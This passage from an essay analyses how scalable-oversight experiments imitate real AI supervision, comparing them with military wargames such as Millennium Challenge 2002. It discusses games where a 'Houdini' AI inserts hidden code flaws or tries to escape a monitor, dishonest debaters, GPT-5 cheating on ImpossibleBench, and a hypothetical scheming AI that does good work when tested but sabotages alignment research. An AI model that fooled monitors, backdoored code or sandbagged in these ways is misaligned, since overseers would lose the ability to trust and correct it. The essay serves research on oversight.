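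To check this shape, the group used a version of Nim in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The perfect strategy is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 and 16, and a player who does this cannot lose. Various models wrote programs that played the game against each other. Scores were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once the models had found the perfect strategy, although some of the weaker models did not fit the curve well. This is good evidence for the curve in a small game that has a perfect strategy, but much weaker evidence about oversight, where nobody knows of one.

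The next step was to play the four oversight games and fit lines to the scores. The table's last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the target system's general ability is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden opponent through discussion and votes | Both sides improve, the Guards faster | 13.5% |
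| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after three rounds | The judge improves, the debaters' score stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must notice that a program contains a hidden flaw | Both sides improve, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping, in a story that a third model narrates | The monitor improves, Houdini's score stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

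These percentages are estimates from the fitted lines, not direct observations. The models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 points, so no two were 400 points apart. The estimates also assume that skill never levels off, although the Nim experiment confirmed that it can.

The paper also uses the percentages to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the paper multiplies the chances, and two steps at 80% each give 64%. It then reports the result for the best number of steps. However, the group only played single steps, and a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail.

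The four percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because random play wins more often in some games than in others. Debate seems to be far ahead, but a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, and the estimate for debate is only 1.7 points higher. That margin hardly supports the conclusion in a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, that "Debate looks workable. The other three do not." The paper does mention the guessing rate and adds that random players almost never win the other games, but this looks doubtful for Mafia. If every vote removed a random player, the villagers would catch their opponent in the first vote one time in six and would win 37.5% of games overall. (This assumes that play begins with a vote; if it begins with the opponent removing a villager, the villagers do better still.)

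What counts as a failure also differs between games. In Debate it is one wrong verdict on one question, whereas in Wargames it is an escape at any point in five simulated months. The two games have similar slopes, with a Guard that improves and a Houdini that does not, yet Debate has the highest success rate and Wargames the lowest. The difference must come mainly from how hard each game is for the Guard to begin with, which the designers set through the rules. The choice of game therefore largely determines the success rate. For example, a rule change worth 100 points to the Guard would raise a 9% chance of winning a single game to 15%.

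The differences between the games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* support the claim that greater ability can favour the overseer in some tasks and the overseen system in others, so a promising trend in one game is a poor reason to expect it elsewhere. The results don't show which game a given real task resembles, and they give no usable probability that real oversight would fail. The paper's stated hope is to estimate that probability eventually, from more realistic games. The paper describes its present games as relatively simple, although its blog version calls them "realistic oversight setups". Bartels's rule of thumb in War on the Rocks, that a wargame is not the best way to get a numerical answer, seems right here.

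Even the trends can be misread. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better at producing a flaw that worked, not because they were better at deception. The reviewer was no less likely to notice a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. In Debate, the same model argues both sides, so when it improves, the honest case improves along with the dishonest one. Houdini's flat score therefore cannot show how much a dishonest debater gains from extra ability.

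### A test for omissions

Designers cannot include every factor from the real problem, so they need a way to decide which omissions matter. For each missing factor, they can ask whether restoring it would change the options, information or incentives of the judge or the AI. The omission is probably harmless if nothing would change; otherwise, they should say which way restoring the factor is likely to move the result, or restore it and test the effect.

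Experiments have shown that options, information and incentives can each matter. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and ask a human. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with reading passages, debate lost some of its advantage over consultancy when the judge could see the passage. Kenton and colleagues' training results show the effect of incentives. In SCUDHunt, switching from voice to text chat changed none of the three much, and scores barely changed. The test is only a guide, because a designer may fail to imagine an option that a cleverer system would find.

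**Long time spans.** A typical debate is over in minutes, whereas AI agents may work for hours or days. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that nobody can read such a record in full, so supervisors have to rely on summaries and decide which agents deserve attention. This changes both the judge's information and the judge's options. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires as more cases arrive. If the system refers too few cases, dangerous actions go through unseen, and if it refers too many, the reviewer starts approving them without looking. The safest referral rate in the model is therefore below 100%. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire this way, and the paper says that only a study of real people could confirm it.

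Small error rates also compound over time. If each check fails with probability *p*, and one failure is enough to lose control for good, the chance of still being in control after *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that chance falls to a half after 69 checks, even though a judge who is right 99% of the time would do very well in a debate experiment. Over a longer period, the AI can also choose when to act. Experimenters can leave out long time spans if they are only testing whether a judge can assess one answer, but not if they are testing whether a company can supervise an agent for a month.

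Leaving out **real stakes** changes the judge's incentives, but not the judge's information or most of the options. A wrong verdict in an experiment has little consequence for the judge. At a company, rejecting a useful system costs money and accepting a dangerous one can hurt people, so the same person might demand more proof or give in to a deadline. Wargame players, too, take more risks when no lives depend on their decisions. Low stakes are tolerable in an experiment that tests whether a judge can recognise the right answer, but not in one that tests whether reviewers would act on their doubts when this delays a product.

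For an AI in training, the reward is the easiest incentive for experimenters to restore, and a prompt may be a poor substitute. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and told others to present the strongest case against every solution. Both groups earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and after training they behaved the same way. Solvers were also told to give wrong answers, and training largely erased the effect of that instruction. Merely telling a model that a great deal is at stake probably does not restore the stakes.

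**Tasks without a single right answer.** *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that fuzzy tasks need human judges. Restoring these tasks to an experiment would change what the judge knows, what the judge and the AI can do, and what training rewards. The judge loses information because there may be no decisive fact to settle the argument. The verdict is no longer simply right or wrong, so the judge needs further options, such as accepting two answers or asking for a better one. The AI can choose among many defensible answers, including one that suits its own ends. Training also rewards persuasion more when no fact can refute a persuasive answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it substantially harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk in such tasks.

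This is the most damaging of the three omissions, and the hardest to repair because the experiment needs an answer key. As a partial remedy, researchers could take an open-ended task, such as summarising a long report, and ask experts to agree beforehand on a few definite errors that no good answer could contain. They could then score whether the judge catches those errors and leave matters of taste unscored. This would still not test whether the judge catches errors that the experts themselves fail to recognise.

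## Imitating the gap in ability between supervisor and AI

Experimenters can leave out long time spans or real stakes, but they have to imitate the capability gap, because without it there is no oversight problem to study. The real gap will probably have several parts. The AI may know facts that the supervisor does not, have read documents that the supervisor has no time for, follow longer chains of reasoning, or argue more persuasively. The supervisor will usually know that the AI is more capable, which may affect how carefully they check its answers. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no current setup reproduces the whole gap. Researchers have imitated different parts of it by recruiting people who know little about a subject, hiding a text from the judge, or using a smaller AI model as the supervisor.

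### Recruiting people who know less

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, so named because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give sound medical advice. The model has learned from a great deal of medical research, but also from debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The non-experts may question or retrain it however they like, but they may not consult a doctor or the medical literature. Once the non-experts are convinced that the model's advice is reliable, doctors check whether it is. If it isn't, the researchers improve the method and try again. The aim is a method that works the first time without doctors, as it would have to in the target problem.

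Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the answer keys of two existing tests, MMLU and QuALITY, replaced the experts. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find what they needed. Five people worked on each test and answered 100 questions. With the model's help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

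These results exclude one person per test who beat the model without help. On the stories, this person scored 89% unaided, compared with 49% for the other four. Excluding them makes sense, since someone who outperforms the model is not a weak supervisor, but it reduced each group to four. Experimenters need to measure the gap for each participant, because a non-expert can outperform the model.

Sandwiching preserves the human side of the gap, because the participants don't know the answers and get confused, bored or overconfident as real supervisors would. It is less clear that they succeed by supervising the model. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longer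 about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

This strategy can produce high scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person defers to the model whenever unsure, the team scores 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%. The team beats both of its members, although the person has never judged an argument. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the team no longer beats the model.

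### Supervisors who expect the model to be right

The researchers then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, and the model's answer was right for three of the four. People scored about 55% unaided and 71% after chatting with the model, but they would have scored 75% by always adopting its answer.

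Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Reading the arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy. It did help on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

The second study gave people a better chance of spotting wrong answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They saw the model's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. One group also received a list of questions to investigate, which the model had written to help them check its answer. That group scored 73% and the other 74%, so again neither did better than if it had accepted every answer. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it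 was wrong, including those who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true claims, and someone who confirms one of them may become more confident in the conclusion too. Another possible explanation is that online sources on these questions mislead anyone who consults them. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the model's answer and scored 73% on average. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study, and two did very badly. Ten people are too few to distinguish between the explanations, but a larger group doing the same could.

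Unlike experiments that balance right and wrong answers, these studies let supervisors reasonably believe that the AI is usually right. The drawback is that errors are rare, and in the second study only 12 of the 48 questions tested whether people could catch one. To preserve that belief, an experimenter can keep the model's real error rate, recruit more people, and report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers. The comparison should also include the score a judge would get by accepting every answer.

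### Hiding a text from the judge

Most early debate experiments created a gap by limiting what the judge could read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work, which mainly used the QuALITY stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried one-turn and two-turn debates between people, and neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters who could quote from a story that the judge could not see, but debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters, for both human and AI judges. They found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

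A debater who can quote a text hidden from the judge has an unusual advantage, because quoting the text can close the gap in knowledge between them. Suppose the question is whether a character stole a watch or received it as a gift, and the honest debater quotes a sentence in which her father hands it to her. Software confirms that the sentence is in the story, and the judge immediately understands it and knows what matters for that question. The dishonest debater cannot invent a sentence in reply, and if he quotes one out of context, the honest debater can quote the context.

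A debater cannot pass superior reasoning to the judge in this way. In the ice-cube debate, the judge can know that the cube floats, contains air and melts, and still not work out what happens to the water. The honest debater has to lead the judge through an argument, and no software confirms that each step is valid. The dishonest debater can offer a false step that looks just as valid.

This difference also helps explain why debate beat consultancy so clearly in the hidden-text experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can reveal that evidence with one quotation. Helping a judge who already has all the evidence but cannot interpret it is harder.

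Kenton and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the hidden text. They used nine sets of questions. In three, only the debaters could read an accompanying article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every set. A judge answering alone is a tougher comparison. On the questions with a hidden article, debate beat a judge who answered alone without the article, but not one who could read it. When nothing was hidden and the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

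How well judges do without debate accounts for much of this change. Judges who cannot see the article often have to guess, so a single relevant quotation can help a great deal. When nothing is hidden, judges start with what they can work out themselves, and debate improves on this only if they can recognise the better argument. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that AI judges have had little practice at judging debates, because developers mostly train models to answer questions.

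The sets of questions differ in content as well as in whether a text was hidden, since some ask about stories and others are mathematics problems. The very difficult GPQA questions avoid this problem because they appear both with a hidden article that explains the answer and without any article. Experimenters who want to know what a hidden text contributes should use such pairs, where the questions stay the same and only the kind of gap changes.

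Hidden-text experiments resemble one real problem: an AI agent may produce more records than any supervisor has time to read, and a second AI could point out the passages that matter. Experiments with stories are fairly good evidence about this case as long as the important passages are short and a supervisor can understand them once they are found. They are poor evidence about cases where the supervisor could not understand the crucial passage even with plenty of time to read it.

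### Letting a small model supervise a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, were concerned with this second case. Their example is an AI that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which people cannot judge reliably. At OpenAI, they imitated the gap with a small AI model that supervised a large one:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, on which it made mistakes.
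2. They trained the large model on those labels, including the mistakes.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do under perfect supervision.

PGR, the share of the performance gap recovered, combines the three scores. Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 81%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. Then

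PGR = (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21 / 30 = 0.7

A PGR of 0 means that the large model is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the large model's score. PGR does not show the size of the gap. If the scores were 88%, 89.4% and 90%, PGR would also be 0.7, though the gap is only two points. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer would raise that PGR by 0.5. PGR also does not show which mistakes remain. In the first example, the large model is still wrong on 19% of the questions, and these could be the ones where a mistake is most dangerous.

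The large model nearly always did better than its supervisor, which is encouraging because the training rewarded it for copying the supervisor's labels. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Adjusting the training to reinforce the large model's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the large model grew. The results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where simple training usually recovered only about 10%. That task is the closest of the three to how companies train chatbots, so the good scores on language questions are a poor guide to results in chatbot training.

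This setup keeps a real difference in learned ability and tests what the strong model learns from weak supervision. But Burns and colleagues concede that it may make the problem look too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. If people train such a model with flawed labels, it could learn to predict the label a person would give, mistakes included. The strong models in the experiment had no such practice at predicting the small models that supervised them, and the larger strong models copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than the smaller ones did. Copying may therefore be a much bigger problem with human supervisors.

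Burns and colleagues also point out that the large models' training text probably included many of the tasks, done by people who could do them. The weak supervisor then only has to bring out an ability that the text already demonstrated. Human writing would not demonstrate superhuman abilities, so weak supervision may not bring them out as easily. A small experiment with image models was somewhat reassuring, because the strong model had learned from unlabeled images and still did much better than its weak supervisor.

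The supervisor and student also came from the same family of models, with the same general design and original training text. People and AI systems have much less in common, so their mistakes may overlap in different ways. Burns and colleagues suggest checking the analogy by having third-graders supervise the strongest current models. If the results look similar to those with small models as supervisors, the small models are probably a reasonable substitute for at least some human supervisors.

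Experimenters also have to decide how large to make the gap. When Anthropic researchers later automated this kind of experiment, they picked a weak model that did better than random guessing and a strong model that did much better than the weak one. Both were small enough to train in under two hours. These criteria are sensible and practical, but they are unrelated to how far ahead of people a future AI might be. A method that works across one gap should at least be tested across several, to see whether it works less well as the gap grows.

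### Human and AI judges of the same kind of debate

Many debate experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge, where the target problem has a person. The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues shows how much this can matter, because it tested human and AI judges on debates about the same topics, without hiding a text from them. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The 100 pairs of true and false statements covered ten developments, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models.

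In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. The opposing debater argued that the government had only paid for research, since nobody can ban something that does not exist. Judges had no text to check this against and were not allowed to look anything up. They read three rounds of argument, with at most 100 words per turn, and then had to decide which account to believe.

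The improvement in human accuracy after a debate was measured in 92 of the 507 human judges, who judged the same pair of statements before and after. Another 80 people questioned a consultant, and the slight fall in their accuracy could easily have been due to chance. The others took part in variations where they discussed the debate in a group or answered a different question afterwards.

The changes of mind suggest that the debate group did not improve merely by guessing again, which could have raised its accuracy because it started below 50%. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. If people had just been guessing again, these shares should have been similar. They were similar after consultancy, where 16 of 39 people (41%) switched from wrong to right and 18 of 41 (44%)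 from right to wrong. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence rating from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they became no more accurate.

The debate result is good evidence that the arguments helped people recognise the truth, but the benefit was modest. After a debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The difference in final scores alone, 53 right out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, could easily be due to chance. Combining verdicts helped more. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers grouped verdicts in threes and gave confident judges more weight. Letting people discuss the debate did not help.

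For AI judges, the results depended on the model:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Larger change than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

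The larger AI models are weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, but they could already answer most of the questions correctly. For them, the experiment mainly tested whether a debate would change their correct answers to wrong ones. After a debate, the accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell to the level of guessing. Two other small models also became less accurate, but by a smaller amount.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and Gemma may be too weak to assess their arguments. But the human judges presumably had the largest gap, and they benefited. The most likely explanation is that a capability gap has several dimensions. The human judges could follow an argument even though they lacked facts, which Gemma apparently could not do despite knowing many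 of them. Ranking judges by a general test score would miss this difference.

To make the AI judges start out more like people, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked. This lowered the starting scores but did not reproduce the human response. Among people who really held such a false belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate, although this group was too small for the change to be statistically significant on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 with a planted false belief went from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. Carro and colleagues concede that the scores may partly reflect how each model handled this conflict. A model playing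 an ignorant person still has the knowledge, and its behaviour depends on how it interprets the role.

Using copies of one AI model to imitate a panel of human judges can also mislead experimenters, because people bring different knowledge and make different mistakes. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement after a debate, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and copies in the minority often gave in even when they were right. In contrast, panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with different assigned personalities, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion.

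An AI judge may thus be a poor stand-in for a person, depending on how the experiment creates the gap. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, debate helped both people and AI judges, probably because neither could know what the hidden story said. When the evidence is general knowledge, AI judges usually know it already and people don't. An experiment with AI judges may still be faithful for a company that plans to use them. To study human supervision, experimenters can try many versions cheaply with AI judges, then show people a sample of the same transcripts. If people and AI judges disagree about which version works better, experimenters shouldn't choose between versions based on the AI results.

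When an AI judge supervises a stronger model that has no reason to mislead it, the judge's best strategy is to accept whatever the stronger model answers, so the experiment doesn't test oversight. Debate avoids this by making one side argue for a wrong answer. Other methods need another source of conflict, or a high score may only show that the stronger model was helpful.

The human results have limits too, because the questions were about single facts, many of which a person with an internet connection could have settled in minutes. The study therefore imitates a supervisor who lacks knowledge, and it gives little evidence about one who must follow a long, difficult chain of reasoning. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists verify them.

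### Testing on a mature field

Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training both use weaker supervisors than a developer would employ for important work. *Protocol evaluations*, an essay on testing plans for the safe use of AI, instead proposes using supervisors as capable as the real ones and having them oversee work in a different field. Suppose a company wants AI to do alignment research. Even the best human researchers know little of what there is to know about alignment, so they may not notice when the AI's work is bad. People who know very little string theory would be in a similar position if they supervised an AI working on it, but physicists have developed string theory for decades and can check the results.

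In this test, the company first removes string theory from the AI's training data so that the AI cannot just repeat published results. It then trains the AI to do string theory exactly as it would have trained it to do alignment research. The supervisors should know about as much string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment. Finally, the company uses the withheld material to judge the AI's work. The test can use the same AI that the company intends to deploy, rather than a small model, so it keeps the AI's real abilities and a realistic level of human ignorance.

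This would be difficult to carry out. Ideas from string theory appear throughout neighbouring areas of physics and mathematics, so removing only the papers with "string theory" in the title would leave much of it in. Nobody has a way to measure whether two groups are equally ignorant of different subjects. String theorists also largely agree on what a correct calculation looks like, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what counts as progress. Supervisors could therefore find it easier to check an AI's work in string theory than in alignment, even if they know equally little about both. Repeating the test in several fields, including some with less agreement, would show how much this difference matters.

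The method could also fail outright, which would be useful to know. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that current scalable oversight ideas would let average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, evaluate new string theory research. These workers may know less about string theory than alignment researchers know about alignment, so their failure would not prove that the researchers would fail too. But if supervisors with a few months of physics training also accepted bad work, a company would have good reason not to rely on the same method for alignment.

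A success is harder to interpret, because a powerful AI will probably notice that it is being tested. This may make little difference for most systems. But an AI that secretly wants to gain power could do excellent work on string theory, which does not threaten its plans, and then do poor work on alignment, which does. The company would conclude that its supervision works and keep using it. *Protocol evaluations* therefore treats the test as a good measure of how well a method works if the AI is not scheming, but a poor measure of how likely scheming is or how well the method would work against a scheming AI.

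## Results produced by the rules and the umpires

Besides imitating the capability gap, experimenters have to write rules, build software and decide who wins. Any of these steps can produce an artifact, the wargamers' term for a result that has nothing to do with the target problem. Rubel traces artifacts to flaws in the simulation that corrupt the links between cause and effect in a game. For example, if an umpire looks up a battle's outcome in the wrong table, the players base their later decisions on a result that should not have occurred.

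An artifact does not average out when people repeat the game, unlike noise, which is random variation between runs. It also differs from deliberate simplification. If a designer shows players only what their scouts could see, a player who guesses wrongly has made a realistic mistake. But if faulty software shows a Red unit far from its true position, the resulting mistake is an artifact. Rubel objects to explaining such mistakes away as enemy deception or equipment failure, unless the designers had built those into the game. Similarly, if a judge picks the wrong debater because the screen swapped their names, the mistake is not evidence that human supervisors are careless.

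### A quick victory in the Global War Game

The main finding of the Naval War College's Global game of 2000, that fast, networked command wins, may have been an artifact of the game. The scenario already rewarded speed, because Blue's commanders had to act very fast in the first exchanges to avoid catastrophic casualties. Rubel objected that the game's directors hurried the players acting as national leaders, who let Blue strike first without the delays of a real government.

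Blue had both a fast network and a fast government, so the game could not separate their effects. If a real government took two days to decide, commanders who could act within minutes would still have to wait, and Red might attack in the meantime. At most, the game is evidence that fast command helps when political permission is immediate. Rubel's criticism is one observer's judgement, but it identifies a specific cause that the official conclusion left out.

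An oversight experiment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its software stops the AI as soon as a supervisor raises an alarm. A method that raises alarms a minute sooner would then look valuable, even though a manager at a real company might take a day to approve the shutdown.

### Luck in a single game

Chance can also mislead when people play a game only once. Rubel describes a board game at the college in which a small Red force destroyed much of a larger Blue fleet. To reflect Red's weakness, the rules gave it a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, a 20% chance. Red rolled five hits in a row, and a Blue player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game." The probability of five straight hits was 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000.

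In a single game, the streak could look like proof that small forces beat large fleets, whereas over a thousand games it would stand out as a freak result. Such a streak is also more likely than the odds of five particular rolls all hitting, because a long game offers many chances for one. If Red rolls 50 times, the chance of five hits in a row somewhere in the game is a little over 1%.

Designers often use dice to stand for everything they have not modelled, such as a brilliant manoeuvre or a tired radar operator. Rubel thinks this goes too far, because those factors are probably much less likely to all favour one side than the dice are. Designers can instead use a table that always gives the same result for the same ratio of forces. This removes luck, but the game is then only as good as the formula behind the table.

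Oversight experiments with AI players can largely avoid being misled by a single lucky run, because experimenters can rerun the same debate many times.

### Deciding outcomes by rule or by judgement

In wargaming, adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' moves. In a rigidly adjudicated game, fixed rules and tables settle every movement, detection and battle, and nobody can steer the result. If the rules represent reality well, analysts can trace the outcome back to the decisions that caused it.

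In a freely adjudicated game, umpires decide what happens. They can allow for moves the rules don't cover, but they have to serve the sponsor's objectives and finish on time. If the sponsor needs a landing on the third day, the umpires may work backwards to find a plausible series of events that leads to one. Rubel thinks such games can still reveal a flaw in a plan or an unexpected connection, but not who would win.

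Umpires are sometimes right to overrule the dice. In a staff wargame before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese umpires restored an aircraft carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel defends this decision, which historians have often cited as a sign of arrogance, because sinking the carrier had taken a very lucky roll for a type of bomber that rarely hit ships. He does criticize the planners for their response when someone asked during the game what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway. They seem to have ignored the question because a serious answer would have upset their plan.

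Most debate experiments are rigidly adjudicated, with a set number of rounds and an answer key that nobody changes afterwards. The wargame in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* is freely adjudicated, because an AI narrator decides whether an escape attempt works. The wargame's success rate therefore depends partly on what the narrator judges plausible.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, which the US Joint Forces Command ran that July and August. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructs the event from interviews with senior officials on both sides. The event cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. The scenario was set in 2007 and pitted a Blue team of 350 against a Red team of 90, widely understood to represent Iraq or Iran. According to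 the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the main purpose was to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command and had picked Van Riper, announced beforehand that this was "free play" and that Red could win. Blue opened with an ultimatum whose final demand was surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He used missiles launched from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, along with speedboats full of explosives. According to Zenko, Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

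The controllers then refloated most of the fleet. In his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper writes that they counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They based this number on what Blue needed to carry on.

The realism of the sinking is still disputed. In *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, a Washington Post article on the declassified report, Jones writes that an adjudicator thought the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. At a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan explained that the real ships in the live exercise had to keep to narrow training lanes near the coast, and that the software moved the simulated fleet to the same positions. He said the Navy would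 normally have stayed over the horizon. The staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had begun firing at civilian traffic.

Van Riper's report partly addresses this. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the losses separately. When the staff discovered that Blue's simulated missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, the officer removed every hit by air-launched missiles, which reduced the losses by only one ship. But this correction does not account for the fleet's position or the defences the staff had switched off, so the number of ships sunk may well be an artifact.

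This doubt does not undermine one finding, that Blue's intelligence method failed. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said at the same briefing that he had seen the attack coming, while Blue's staff had no idea. The staff were relying on operational net assessment, a new way of combining intelligence that was one of the concepts being tested, and Cash said it had "obviously" failed. Faulty ship defences could not have caused that failure, although the fleet's odd position may have made the attack more tempting.

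The later part of the game is harder to defend as a test. Van Riper reports that the rules for night operations changed three times in three days, and that one version let Blue's ground forces, but not Red's, start a fight. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to Red's chief of staff. Red could not use its chemical weapons. Zenko adds that the controllers forbade Red to fire on incoming transport aircraft and made it put its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days but stayed on as an adviser.

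At one point, Blue could not gather enough force to attack four disputed islands, so the controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender. Van Riper thought Blue might have struggled because the designers had made Red too strong, because Blue's intelligence concept had failed, or because the simulation had left Red with too many troops. The controllers gave up a chance to find out which when they scripted the surrender.

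Kernan argued in his defence that the live part of the exercise left no room for delay. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated a landing zone with chemicals, real commanders would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the exercise's schedule allowed neither. Zenko told Jones that refloating the fleet was reasonable because thousands of troops were waiting to train. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the result in advance. But Zenko quotes the command's final report, in which it conceded that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory.

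These statements are compatible if the controllers started without a fixed result and imposed one as they ran out of time. In either case, Blue's victory after the restart is not evidence that its concepts would beat an enemy who was free to respond. The restart was still useful for training troops and testing communications.

Accounts also differ on what the command claimed afterwards. At the September briefing, Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts and said that another, effects-based operations, was not ready. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge served on a Pentagon red team that supported the event. In War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, they recall that Kernan's deputy declared the concepts validated. They also write that the controllers restored the fleet several times and took away more of Red's capabilities each time. The controllers had promised that the analysis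 would include the earlier results, but according to Anderson and Dilegge it did not.

### Pressure from sponsors and bosses

Anderson and Dilegge blame the way the command organised the event. The people who had developed the concepts oversaw Blue, Red and the controllers, and also ran the analysis. Anderson and Dilegge compare this arrangement to letting students grade their own tests. Cash confirmed at the briefing that his directorate had developed the concepts and designed the experiment. He also said that he works hard to make a concept fail. He may have meant it, but outsiders cannot tell how hard someone tried when the same office also interprets the result.

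*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes three groups who can damage a game in this way: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. Downes-Martin once watched a superior and a sponsor's representative force changes on a major game halfway through, against the director's objections. The game lost information the sponsor needed, and nobody could relate what happened before the changes to what happened after. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team of players redesigned the game during play, and the four-star sponsor received worse results.

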